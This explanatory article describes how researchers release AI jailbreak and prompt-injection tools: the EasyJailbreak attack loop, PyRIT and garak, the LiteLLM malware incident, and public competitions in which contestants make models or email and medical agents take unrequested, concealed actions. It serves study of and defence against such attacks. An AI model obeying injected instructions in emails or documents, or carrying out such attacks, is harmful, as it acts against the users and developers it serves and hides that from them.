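# How researchers release attack tools for AI systems as websites, packages and data

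## What do researchers release when they publish an attack on an AI model?

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model produce output its safeguards are meant to block. The models are mostly large language models, such as ChatGPT, which write text in reply to a request (a prompt). Their developers train them to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or malware. Researchers at universities and companies look for inputs that get past this training and publish what they find. Along with a paper, they often release a program that anyone can install, a public website, or a file of the prompts and answers from their experiments.

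Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. In *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, a survey from the bank Capital One, Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) argue that developers need it because they can only defend against attacks they know about. Finding those attacks in advance has proved hard. In 2016 users provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into sending racist messages to a large audience. GPT-4, a far more capable system, was later vulnerable to attacks of a kind that its safety training had not covered. Companies hire people to attack a model before its release, but this is expensive and the attempts tend to repeat a few patterns, so researchers have turned to software that generates and runs attacks automatically.

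### Counting successes

A judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) includes the judge in its formal definition of the task, which is to find a prompt for which the judge, given a harmful goal and the model's answer, returns "true".

Purpura and colleagues describe four ways to judge whether an attack succeeded. A keyword list is cheap and easy to adjust but ignores the answer's meaning. A text classifier does better if it was trained on examples of the relevant kind of harm. A second language model is easy to set up, but it is slow and can do badly in specialist fields such as finance. Human reviewers catch implications that software misses, but they get tired and often disagree about what counts as a successful attack.

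Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which the judge counts the attack as a success. If a team tries an attack on 100 harmful requests and the judge counts 40 successes, the ASR is 40%.

The attack success rate (ASR) can change a good deal while the attack stays the same. Suppose an attack works on 40 of 100 requests, for an ASR of 40%. A stricter judge might reject ten of those 40 because the model agreed to help and then wrote nothing useful, which lowers the ASR to 30%. Or suppose the team allowed five tries at each request, and each of the 40 succeeded on exactly one try. The attack then succeeded on 40% of the requests but on only 8% of the 500 tries. Purpura and colleagues define ASR as successful attacks over total attempts, which leaves open what counts as one attempt. They also point out that ASR has conventionally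 not measured whether the answer was relevant or useful to the person asking, and that other researchers have proposed an "attack effectiveness rate" that does.

A reader can't learn much from "40%" alone in a paper. They would also want to know which requests the researchers used, which judge scored the answers and how many tries each request got, and preferably to see the answers.

### From a description to full logs

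There are roughly seven things a team can release, and each gives a reader something that the one before it did not.

1. A description of the method. The reader learns the idea, can argue with it and, given skill and time, can write a program that does the same.
2. The code. Now the reader can run the attack as its authors wrote it, including all the small choices that never made it into the paper. Getting it to work on another machine is still the reader's problem.
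3. An installable package. One command fetches the attack along with the other software it depends on. The reader can call it from their own programs, or build on it, without first taking somebody's research code apart.
4. A hosted website. This removes the programming. Anyone with a browser can look through results or try a demonstration, within the limits the owner has set.
5. Working prompts. The reader can send these to any model, including ones the authors never tested, and needs no attack software. A developer can also use them as training examples of what to refuse.
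6. Model responses. With these the reader can check the judge. Somebody who doubts the 40 successes can read the 40 answers and count again, even if the company has since changed the model or withdrawn it.
7. Full logs, meaning the settings, the scores, the failed attempts and the number of queries. The reader can work out the ASR again from the beginning, see what each success cost, and look for the place where two experiments that should agree went different ways.

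When researchers describe an attack without releasing its code, others have to rebuild it before they can test it. *EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the source code for earlier jailbreak methods is often missing, which makes rebuilding them slow and error-prone. Earlier, *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017) found that code for most known attacks on image classifiers either was not public or worked with only one programming framework. It also found that versions of the same attack often differed in too many details for their results to be compared directly. A rebuilt attack that scores badly may therefore reflect a weak method or a faulty copy.

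The list is also not ordered by danger. A website that only displays stored results may be less useful to an attacker than plain code. Working prompts probably take the least skill to misuse, since an attacker only has to copy and paste them. A successful response contains the text that the safeguards should have stopped, so anyone who downloads the file has that text without attacking anything. Logs mostly help people who want to check the work, although a record of what failed would also save an attacker some time.

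### Websites, package indexes and shared data

Researchers release attack material as websites, packages and data. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues used all three for a single attack framework, which is software that runs one or more attack methods against a chosen model and reports the results. Their abstract lists a web platform, a published package and the experimental outputs (the prompts, responses, scores and logs from an experiment).

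The research team usually runs the website, deciding what visitors see and changing or closing the site when it likes. A company may well own the computers that host the site. For example, Chao and colleagues maintain their public table of results at an address belonging to GitHub, the code-hosting company.

A package index is a public service from which programmers install software by name. The standard index for the programming language Python is PyPI, the Python Package Index, which the non-profit Python Software Foundation runs. The researchers upload each version of their package to the index, and anyone can download a copy.

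Researchers share data in a repository, an online store of a project's code and files that usually keeps a history of changes. Zhou and colleagues put their outputs on GitHub. Chao and colleagues put a set of 300 prompts and responses for testing judges on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. They note that the team behind HarmBench, another benchmark, put its jailbreak prompts on Zenodo, an archive for research files. Researchers choose what to upload, though the host can refuse to carry it.

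Researchers can keep more control over an attack if they release it as a website rather than as a package or data file. If the website runs the attack on their own machines, they can keep the code to themselves and switch the attack off. With a package or data file, they can delete the original but not the copies that other people have already downloaded.

### Checking and misuse

Researchers release all this so that others can check their results and build on them. Chao and colleagues say that many jailbreak studies don't allow this. Some withhold the prompts, some keep the code closed, and some depend on a company's model that keeps changing, so the experiment can't be repeated exactly a few months later.

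Researchers withhold material because it can also be used to do harm. Attack tools are almost by definition dual-use, meaning they are useful for both protection and harm. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the "dual-use potential" of their software in an ethics statement, and Chao and colleagues say researchers in the field are generally hesitant to publish working prompts.

In some releases, researchers can partly separate research use from misuse. A general description of a method lets other researchers discuss it while leaving a would-be attacker with a lot of work to do. This separation is much harder with a working prompt, because researchers check it by sending it to the model and seeing whether the forbidden answer comes back, which is also how someone would misuse it.

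### From network scanners to language models

People were having this argument about security software long before language models existed. In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that both administrators and intruders could use to find weaknesses in networked computers. On the day of the release The Independent warned of the power it would give to malicious hackers, and repeated an industry newspaper's comparison with "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". Network operators had some notice. *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center, which handles computer-security incidents, is dated two days before the release and draws on a review of a test version by the centre's staff.

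Metasploit, released in 2003, is an open-source framework for testing whether an intruder could break into a computer. Its design is modular, so the user can freely combine an exploit (code that gets in through a bug) with a payload (code that runs once inside). Security testers adopted it widely, but it works just as well for people who don't have permission to test a system.

Machine learning researchers then adopted the idea. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) includes an appendix of the open-source attack software available at the time. One entry, a framework called deep-pwning, has the heading "Metasploit for machine learning". Two others came from the University of Cagliari: AdversariaLib, for testing classifiers under attack, and ALFASVMLib, for attacks that ruin a classifier by mislabelling some of its training data.

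Most of these early libraries dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. The standard case is a photograph that an image classifier puts in the wrong category because of changes too small for a person to notice. CleverHans was among the first libraries to collect such attacks in one place. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) explains why researchers needed it. When a team reports that its model stands up well to an attack, the model may be robust or the team's version of the attack may be weak, and nobody can tell which from the reported number alone. If everybody runs the same reference version, a weak attack becomes a much less likely explanation.

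Rauber and colleagues at the University of Tübingen released Foolbox, a package of attacks, in 2017. They measure a model's robustness by the smallest change that fools it, averaged over many inputs. Finding the true smallest change is nearly impossible in practice. The change an attack finds may be bigger than necessary, so a weak attack makes the model look stronger than it is. The researchers therefore propose running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change that any of them finds. If one attack needs a change of size 5 to fool the model on a given picture and another needs 2, the smallest change for that picture is at most 2. This only works if somebody has put many attacks in one package. Foolbox had more than 15, which ran on six machine-learning frameworks.

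Both teams also use version numbers to show which results can be compared, because a bug fix in an attack can change the score of every model tested with it. The CleverHans developers raise the first part of the version number whenever a fix affects benchmark results, and they ask researchers to compare only results from versions with the same first part. In Foolbox, a change that can affect results may raise only the second part, so the first two parts have to match. Researchers using either package therefore have to report which version they used. A standalone script on a personal home page would not normally come with such a rule.

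IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, first described in 2018, put attacks and defences in the same library. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) is written for researchers comparing methods at scale and developers protecting a product. The toolbox includes ways to detect altered inputs and poisoned training data. All three libraries carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code for any purpose.

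Language models changed what researchers release when they publish an attack. A program can check whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded by seeing whether the predicted category changed, but a jailbreak needs a judge to decide whether it worked. Chao and colleagues observe that the field has no standard definition of a valid jailbreak, whereas researchers on image classifiers already had a shared benchmark. The answer to a successful jailbreak can also be harmful to share, while an altered photograph does not harm the person who looks at it.

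Newer frameworks therefore include judges along with the attacks. In March 2025, Purpura and colleagues named PyRIT, garak and Giskard as examples. In PyRIT, one system attacks, another responds and a third evaluates the exchange. Garak adds detailed logs and reports, and Giskard is meant for use at the scale of a large company. EasyJailbreak, which Zhou and colleagues released a year earlier, breaks published jailbreak methods into parts that users can recombine, much as Metasploit lets users combine exploits and payloads.

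## How does a packaged attack library work?

A library is a collection of code that other programs can call. An attack library puts published jailbreaks in one place, so a researcher can test a model against ten of them without writing ten programs. EasyJailbreak is a good example because it is small and its parts are easy to tell apart. A team at Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory released it in early 2024 and described it in a paper that March.

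Zhou and colleagues divide a jailbreak attack into four jobs, each done by a separate component: choosing a prompt, changing it, discarding changes that are bound to fail, and checking the model's answer. A published method is then a particular choice of components, which the team calls a recipe.

### The four components

Before an attack starts, the user supplies requests that the target model should refuse, along with a few seeds, which are templates with a gap where the request goes. The user also chooses the target model and any others the recipe needs. Some recipes use a model to write new prompts, and many use one to judge the target's answers. A single model can do both, as GPT-4 does in the paper's example.

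The selector receives the pool of candidate prompts and returns the ones to try next. Without it, the pool can become unmanageably large. If every prompt produces five variants and each of those produces five more, a single seed has 125 descendants in the third round. The simplest selector picks at random, and another works through the pool in order. Others use earlier results. One uses upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard algorithm for choosing among options whose success rates are unknown. It ranks each candidate by its average success so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the program tries that candidate more often. A template that has worked on three tries out of ten can therefore rank below one that has been tried only once.

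The mutator receives a prompt and returns one or more altered versions of it. Some mutators apply a fixed rule, so the same input always gives the same output. Others ask a language model to rewrite the prompt, which requires an extra query and may give a different result each time. A third kind uses gradients, which are numbers calculated inside a model that measure how a small change to the prompt would affect the answer. Calculating gradients requires a copy of the model, so these mutators can't run directly on a model that a company offers only through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another).

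The constraint filters the altered prompts, and each one it removes avoids a query to the target. Mutators work partly by chance, so some prompts drift away from the original request. One constraint uses a language model to check whether a prompt is still on topic. Another removes prompts that have become harmless, because an answer to them wouldn't show that the attack worked. A third removes text with high perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model rates a passage.

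The evaluator is the judge, built as a replaceable part. It receives the target's answer and returns either a verdict or a score from 0 to 9. Zhou and colleagues compared several evaluators on 400 answers that people had already labelled. GPT-4 Turbo was right 93.5% of the time and took 12 minutes, while a small classifier was right 90.5% of the time and took 15 seconds. The classifier may be the better choice for an attack that has to check thousands of answers as it runs.

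Few recipes use all four components. One of the methods in the paper has only an evaluator, since it involves no selecting, altering or filtering, while GPTFuzzer can use five selectors and six mutators. Sharing components between recipes saves work. Five recipes use the same evaluator, and three use the same rephrasing mutator. Someone with a new idea for altering prompts only has to write a mutator and can reuse existing components for the rest.

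The paper gives the number of its methods as 11 in the abstract and 12 in the introduction. Its table of recipes has 12 rows, but the experiments leave out TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which probably explains the difference.

### One request through the loop

Suppose a model refuses a request when asked directly, and a user wants to know whether an attack can make it answer. The user loads three seed templates and starts the attack.

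The selector picks one template. The mutator writes four versions of it, and the constraint discards one that is off topic. The program puts the request into the remaining three, sends them to the target and collects three answers. The evaluator scores these 1, 0 and 4. None reaches the user's success threshold of 8, so the three prompts go back into the pool with their scores.

In the second round, the selector picks the prompt that scored 4 as the most promising. The mutator writes four versions of it, and this time all four pass the constraint. The target refuses three and answers the fourth, which the evaluator scores at 9, so the attack on this request ends. If the attack had kept failing, it would have stopped at the limit set by the user.

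The target received seven queries, and the final report records one success on one request, an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. The ASR would be the same if the attack had needed 700 queries. The report also gives the perplexity of the responses and the details of each request, including the prompts, the model's replies and the evaluations. These details help show what went wrong with a model, but they also make the file sensitive, since it holds a working prompt next to the harmful answer it produced.

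The user sees very little of how the library works. The example in the paper is about fifteen lines long. It names a recipe, a target, a judge and a standard set of harmful requests, and the last line starts the attack. People who don't program can look at a demonstration on the project's website.

### What packaging adds to a repository

All of this would also run from a plain repository, but the user would have to copy the files, work out which other software the files depend on, and fix whatever broke. With a package, the user avoids most of that work.

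A programmer installs a packaged library by name. PyPI has a page for each package, and a programmer who types an install command with the name "easyjailbreak" gets the files from there, usually through pip, Python's standard installer. The programmer doesn't need to know where the authors keep their code or how they have arranged it.

Each release also has a version number and its own page. PyPI's *Easy Jailbreak toolkit* page for version 0.1.1 lists two files, one with the source code and one ready to install, and gives hashes for the installable file. A hash is a long number that a computer calculates from a file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. A researcher who reports using version 0.1.1 has therefore identified an exact set of files. A repository also keeps a history of changes, but if a paper links only to the repository, readers see whatever it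 contains on the day they look.

A package also declares its dependencies, the other packages it needs to run, and pip installs them along with it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists 25 for EasyJailbreak. Some have a minimum version, such as OpenAI's own library, which must be 1.0.0 or later. Others, such as the numerical library NumPy, can be any version. If a dependency has a minimum version but no maximum, pip normally installs the newest release, so two people who install the same version of EasyJailbreak a year apart will get the same EasyJailbreak code but quite different versions of the packages it depends on.

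A package's interface is the set of names and settings through which other programs use it. If the developers rename something, every program that uses the old name stops working. PyRIT, Microsoft's attack framework, went through such changes early in its development. In the version 0.10.0 notes in Microsoft's *Releases*, the developers wrote that they had rewritten large parts of the package to give attacks a better structure, and that they would follow a "deprecation strategy" for future interface changes. Under such a strategy, the old name usually keeps working for a few releases, with a warning, so that users have time to adapt.

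A stable interface lets other people build on a package without copying it. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced a testing service for the company's cloud customers that includes PyRIT. NVIDIA's *garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)* is a separate package that wraps the company's garak scanner for use with NeMo Evaluator, its set of tools for testing models. People who use an attack through products like these may never see the name of the library that runs it or the paper the attack came from.

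### What happened to EasyJailbreak after its release

EasyJailbreak has had at least three numbered releases. Safety CLI, a company that checks Python packages for vulnerabilities, reproduces their release notes. Version 0.1.1 was the first official release. The next fixed a naming inconsistency, reported by a user, that had made some scripts fail. Version 0.1.3 merged three pull requests (proposed code changes), and the team thanked the open-source community for them.

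In November 2024, the *Easy Jailbreak toolkit* page on PyPI, the Python package index, still listed 0.1.2 as the version to install. It carried a notice that the author had provided no description, so programmers would have had to look elsewhere for instructions. When Ecosyste.ms last read the project's repository, in August 2025, it dated the most recent change to 27 March 2025, about a year after the paper.

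The project appears dormant on that evidence, which does not cover changes after August 2025. Research code often goes dormant because teams get credit for the paper and very little for maintaining the software. People can usually still install a dormant package from the index, but nobody adds newly published attacks or updates the code when a dependency changes.

### PyRIT and garak

Large companies own two of the best-known alternatives and pay people to maintain them. Microsoft (2024) announced PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, on 22 February 2024, a few weeks before the EasyJailbreak paper. Garak, the Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit, dates from 2023 and later moved to NVIDIA.

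EasyJailbreak is for researchers who want to compare attack methods under the same conditions, while PyRIT is for people testing a finished product. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT* page on PyPI, the package offers automated scans, attacks that adapt over several turns of a conversation, and tools that let testers steer an attack themselves. It can also operate a web browser, so a tester can attack a complete application, including any filters the developer has put around the model.

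Garak is closer to a virus scanner. The user names a model, and by default garak runs every test it has. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* page compares it to Metasploit and nmap, a program that looks for open connections on a network. Besides jailbreaks, garak tests for false claims, leaks of training data and code that refers to packages that don't exist.

All three frameworks have roughly the same parts under different names. The PyRIT terms below come from AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, and the garak terms come from NVIDIA's page.

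| Job | EasyJailbreak | PyRIT | garak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting to the model | target model | target | generator |
| Altering the prompt | mutator | converter | part of the probe |
| Judging the answer | evaluator | scorer | detector |
| Running the steps in order | recipe | orchestrator | harness |
| Keeping the results | report | memory | evaluator and logs |

EasyJailbreak and garak use the term "evaluator" differently. In EasyJailbreak, it determines whether an attack worked, while in garak it summarises results the detectors have already produced.

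The scores aren't calculated the same way either. Garak sends each prompt ten times by default and counts every answer separately. If a model fails once in ten tries on every prompt, garak reports a failure rate of 10%, while a researcher who counts a prompt as failed after any failed try would report 100%.

The licences affect who can build on the code. EasyJailbreak is released under the GNU General Public License, version 3. Anyone may use and change the code, but a company that distributes a product containing it has to publish that product's source code on the same terms. PyRIT has the MIT licence and garak the Apache 2.0 licence, which both let companies use the code in closed-source products. The developers of garak claim on its NVIDIA site that many companies have built successful products on the tool.

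New attacks get into garak and PyRIT mostly through pull requests, which the maintainers accept or reject. In garak, an attack is a plugin called a probe. The contributor starts from a standard base class (partly written code that sets how the plugin must behave), overrides as little of it as possible, and tests the result against a dummy model that always returns an empty answer. Microsoft says contributors to PyRIT don't have to be employees or experienced red teamers, and it marks the tasks it wants help with. In early 2026, AppSec Santa counted 117 contributors to PyRIT and 71 to garak.

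Attacks also pass from one framework to another. EasyJailbreak took most of its selectors from GPTFuzzer and a constraint from TAP. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess*, an independent review, notes that PyRIT 1.0.0 included techniques its developers had carried over from garak. Once a popular package includes an attack under a permissive licence, the attack's authors have little control over where else it appears.

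Both company tools were still changing quickly in 2026. PyRIT went from version 0.11.0 in February to 1.2.1 on PyPI by early December. According to Rubinlake, version 1.0.0 came out on 24 July and 1.1.0 on 4 September, and PyRIT was downloaded from PyPI about 80,000 times in the 30 days to the end of September. Garak reached 0.14.0 in February and 0.15.0 by June. It had 36 versions by the start of April, or roughly one a month since 2023, according to DepScope, an automated index of packages.

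Because garak is updated often, a score from February may not be comparable with one from June if a probe or a detector changed in between. This is less of a problem with EasyJailbreak, which is not changing.

### When a dependency turns malicious

Installing a package means running code written mostly by people the user has never heard of. DepScope lists 58 dependencies for garak 0.14.1, including some that only its developers need for testing, and 101 for PyRIT 0.13.0. Each dependency has its own maintainers, and many have dependencies of their own. PyPI does not vet them, and a note on its package pages describes it as a place for distributing packages, "not a service for auditing them".

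People who use attack libraries have more to lose than most because of the keys they hold. An API key is a secret string that identifies a customer to a company such as OpenAI, and anyone who has it can send requests at the customer's expense. A tester who compares models needs keys from several companies. Under Garak's instructions, users put their keys for OpenAI, Cohere, Groq, NVIDIA and Amazon into environment variables, which are settings that any program started from the same session can normally read. Someone testing for a developer may also have a key to a model that the public can't use yet.

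In March 2026 thieves targeted this kind of secret. LiteLLM, a library from the company BerriAI, gives a program a single way to call more than 100 model providers. Attack tools use it to avoid writing a separate connection to each one. Garak depends on it, PyRIT offers it as an optional extra, and JailbreakBench's code can call it.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) both confirm that LiteLLM releases contained malware for stealing credentials. According to the *Security Update*, someone published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on 24 March. Their code searched a computer for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys used to log in to other machines, then sent what it found to a server the attackers controlled.

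*LiteLLM supply chain compromise* (Dora and Berenstein, 2026) describes how the attackers got in through a security tool. On 19 March a group known as TeamPCP published a malicious release of Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's automated build system ran the latest release of Trivy on LiteLLM's code and gave it access to every secret in the system, including the token for uploading to PyPI. The malicious Trivy copied that token, and five days later the attackers used it to upload their own versions of LiteLLM. They never changed the project's source code, so anyone who had read it on GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

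LiteLLM estimates that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI puts it at 2 hours and 32 minutes, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before anybody reported a problem. PyPI's figure is the better one to use, since PyPI runs the index and carried out the quarantine. LiteLLM is more cautious in its advice, and asks anyone who installed the package during a window of more than five hours that day to check their machine.

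In that time people and automated systems downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI used that number to estimate that 40 to 50% of users install whatever version is newest. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or about 258,000 over 152 minutes, and the malicious downloads were 46% of that. The rest of the users had pinned LiteLLM, meaning they had told the installer to fetch one particular version, and they kept getting a safe one.

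At least one maker of testing tools, Giskard, had to warn its own users. Giskard, where Dora and Berenstein work, publishes an open-source library for testing language models. Some of its packages install LiteLLM automatically, so anyone who installed one of them on 24 March could have received the malware without choosing to install LiteLLM. Giskard's paying customers were safe because the company had pinned an earlier version for them. A new installation of garak that day may have carried the same risk, but this can't be confirmed from DepScope's list, which doesn't include the range of LiteLLM versions that garak accepted.

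LiteLLM later told its users about a malicious release of another garak dependency, mistralai, the official library for the French company Mistral's models. PyPI expects more of these attacks, because the tokens stolen from a developer's machine in one attack let thieves upload malicious versions of that developer's packages in the next.

PyPI recommends two defences for people who install packages. One is a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every dependency so that the installer rejects anything that doesn't match. The other is a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any release less than, say, three days old. PyPI quarantined the two malicious LiteLLM versions within three hours, so a three-day cooldown would have kept both out.

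Both defences leave users on older software, which carries its own risks. After the attack, LiteLLM advised people to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had a clean release. It later announced a separate flaw in its proxy server (a program that passes requests on to model providers) that affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Someone who ran the proxy and left the old version pinned could have stayed exposed to this flaw. LiteLLM changes quickly, and by late November 2026 it had reached version 1.110.4. PyPI suggests combining a cooldown with a scanner that flags urgent security fixes.

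Package maintainers can also make their uploads harder to hijack. With Trusted Publishing, an approved build service uploads to PyPI using a short-lived token, so there is no lasting password to steal. LiteLLM adopted it after the attack, and Giskard already used it. According to their PyPI pages, neither PyRIT 1.2.1 nor garak 0.15.0 was uploaded through Trusted Publishing. This doesn't suggest that anyone tampered with them, and their owners may protect their uploads in other ways. PyRIT's files also lacked provenance, an optional record that lets users verify where and how a package was built.

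Fewer dependencies would also help. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pyrit* shows that Microsoft has made some of PyRIT's dependencies optional, including its speech software. A tester who only works with text then has less to install and fewer outside developers to trust.

The remaining precaution is to limit what a malicious dependency could steal. Dora and Berenstein fault LiteLLM's build system for giving a scanner secrets it didn't need, and testers can make the same mistake with an attack library. If they run the library on a separate machine that holds one key, for the model under test and with a low spending limit, a malicious dependency can steal only that key.

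## What do public websites for attacks add?

People who visit a website don't need to know how to program, and they don't install anything, so a malicious package can't steal their keys. Researchers run three main kinds of site. A demonstration site shows what an attack did, a leaderboard ranks attacks and defences by their results, and a competition invites the public to attack live models and records what they try.

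### Demonstrations and leaderboards

Zhou and colleagues built EasyJailbreak's demonstration site so that visitors could read jailbreak dialogues and compare the answers different attacks produced. A screenshot in their paper shows ChatGPT's reply to PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another model complies. The site is a quick way to see what a jailbreak looks like, but it can't show how often an attack works, because each stored dialogue records only one attempt.

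JailbreakBench's leaderboard has a row for each attack on each model, with or without a defence. Each row gives the attack success rate (ASR), the average number of queries and how much access to the model the attacker needed. It also links to the stored prompts and responses.

Visitors can filter the table, for example to see whether a defence that blocks high-perplexity text protects the small open model Llama-2-7B. Chao and colleagues tested four attacks on that combination. Three had an ASR of 0% or 1%, but the fourth reached 73%, so the defence is poor against anyone who knows about the fourth. The leaderboard lists an average of only 25 queries for that attack, which leaves out the queries its inventors used to prepare a template beforehand.

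Anyone can submit an attack by running the benchmark's code and sending the results through the project's GitHub repository. A public ranking gives people a reason to game it, so attacks may not use the leaderboard's judge while searching for prompts. Otherwise, they might find prompts that fool the judge rather than the model. The maintainers may also check entries by hand and flag those with many false successes.

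A defence could reach the top of the table by making a model refuse every request. The maintainers therefore flag any defence that makes a model refuse more than 90% of a set of 100 harmless requests. A defence that made a model refuse 85% of them would not be flagged, even though the model would be useless to most people.

### HackAPrompt and Tensor Trust

The big public competitions have mostly dealt with prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes a model abandon its developer's or user's instructions. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes an early competition with ten challenges. Each was a prompt for an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence into Spanish, with a gap for the contestant's text. The contestant had to make the model print "I have been PWNED" or reveal a hidden key. The organisers chose these goals because a program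 can check them and the output is harmless.

Contestants worked on a web page called the playground. They picked a challenge and one of three models (GPT-3, ChatGPT or Google's FlanT5-XXL), typed their text and read the result. They then submitted their best prompts to the leaderboard. They solved nine of the challenges within a few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis.

The success rate was 7.7% for the 560,161 prompts that people tried on the playground and 83.2% for the 41,596 they entered for the leaderboard. Both used the same challenges and models, but people entered prompts they had already seen work.

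The prizes also affected the data. The organisers expected GPT-3 to be the most popular target because it was the default choice and had fewer defences than ChatGPT, but it received only about a tenth of the playground prompts. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which gave double points for beating ChatGPT, and to a separate $2,000 prize for FlanT5-XXL.

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a web game in which players wrote both the attacks and the defences. Each player had a bank account guarded by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and wrote instructions telling the model to grant access only to someone with a secret code. Other players tried to get in without the code, and a successful attacker took part of the balance. The game produced 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences. Each attack record includes a time and a player number, so researchers can trace how a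 player developed an attack over successive attempts.

### Competitions with agents

Newer competitions test agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a web browser. The attacker often can't prompt the agent directly and instead hides instructions in something the agent will read, a technique called indirect prompt injection.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft contest with a simulated email assistant. Contestants wrote an email meant to make the assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. The assistant ran on either GPT-4o-mini or Phi-3, a small open model from Microsoft, and contestants had several defences to get past.

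In the first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, contestants submitted about 371,000 emails. The assistant retrieved 362,000 of them, and the defences missed 180,000 of those. Only 7,200 of the missed emails made the assistant try to send anything, and about 3,000, less than 1% of all submissions, made it send the right message to the right address. The defences caught another 21,400 emails that would otherwise have succeeded, so they stopped nearly nine in ten of the attacks that worked on the model.

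Microsoft then strengthened the defences, blocked close copies of the earlier attacks and reopened the contest for five weeks. In this second phase nobody beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences switched on.

Gray Swan AI, a security company, runs the Arena, a website that hosts a series of competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one of them, a month-long challenge in March and April 2025 with 22 models and 44 scenarios. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk, and the contestant had to get another patient's records out of it. Every model failed repeatedly. Indirect attacks worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Software judged the entries first, and experts from the British and American government AI institutes heard appeals.

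*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later three-week contest in the Arena. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The figures below come from the organisers' papers, but Abdelnabi and colleagues are the source for the attack text from the 2025 Gray Swan challenge.

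| Competition | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Models | Attack text published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | over 2,800 | 601,757 | 77,936 | 3 | yes |
| LLMail-Inject | 839 | 461,640 | about 3,000 in the first phase | 2 | yes |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | over 62,000 | 22 | no |
| Gray Swan, 2026 paper | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 13 | 95 attacks |

The table can't be used to rank the competitions by difficulty, because success rates depend on which attempts are counted. In the later Gray Swan contest, people could try an attack as often as they liked before asking for a verdict, and they asked for 67,634 verdicts. The success rate is 3.2% if every try counts and 12.8% if only the judged entries do. Dziemian and colleagues use the lower figure.

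### What a competition provides that a package can't

A competition brings in people who haven't read the papers, and some of them find new attacks, whereas a package contains attacks that are already known. HackAPrompt's contestants found at least one kind of attack that was new to the organisers. When Abdelnabi and colleagues grouped the 208,095 distinct prompts in their dataset by similarity, one method left 92,615 ungrouped. Earlier test sets for indirect injection typically had between 100 and 1,000 examples, many made from a few fixed templates.

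Still, having many participants doesn't guarantee varied attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of near-identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and four of the families each came from a single person. The most successful family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A few skilled people probably produce most of the successful attacks in any contest of this kind.

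Competitions are also cheap. The 2025 Gray Swan challenge paid out $171,800, or about 10 cents per attempt and $3 per success, not counting the cost of running the models and the site. Professional testers could hardly work at those rates, while most contestants presumably won nothing.

Some of the models in the 2025 challenge had not been released yet. Their developers could let the public attack these models through the Arena without handing them over or revealing their names. Someone with an attack package can only test models they can already access.

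Because every attempt passes through the operator's servers, the operator can record failures as well as successes. Abdelnabi and colleagues used their records to calculate the share of teams attempting each level that eventually solved it. On the GPT-4o-mini levels where contestants also had to extract a figure from another email, 60% of teams got past a text classifier (a program trained to recognise attacks), 32% got past a language model asked to flag attacks, and 17% got past all the defences together. They prefer this measure to ASR because ASR depends on where people spend their time. If one team sends 1,000 failed emails to a level, that level's ASR falls a good deal, but the team still counts only once in the share of teams that solved it.

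The records also show how much work a defence creates for attackers. Teams that got past the text classifier needed 89 attempts on average before their first success, while those that got past the language model needed 506. The number of attempts varied hugely between teams, so these averages are a rough guide at best, but nobody could calculate them from a file containing only successful prompts.

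A website's operator can also limit how people attack and change the limits during play, whereas someone who has downloaded an attack package can ignore any limits its developers set. HackAPrompt allowed each team 500 submissions a day. In Tensor Trust, the leading players started reusing old attacks on weak accounts, so the developers divided accounts into ranks and restricted what players could type when attacking a lower-ranked one, in some cases banning vowels.

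### How much the organisers publish

Anyone can download the data from HackAPrompt, Tensor Trust and LLMail-Inject. Toyer and colleagues left out a few Tensor Trust entries that broke the game's terms, for example by including adult content. Microsoft also released the LLMail-Inject software, except for its own text classifier. It published the classifier's output for every email instead, so others can check the results but can't rerun the whole contest exactly.

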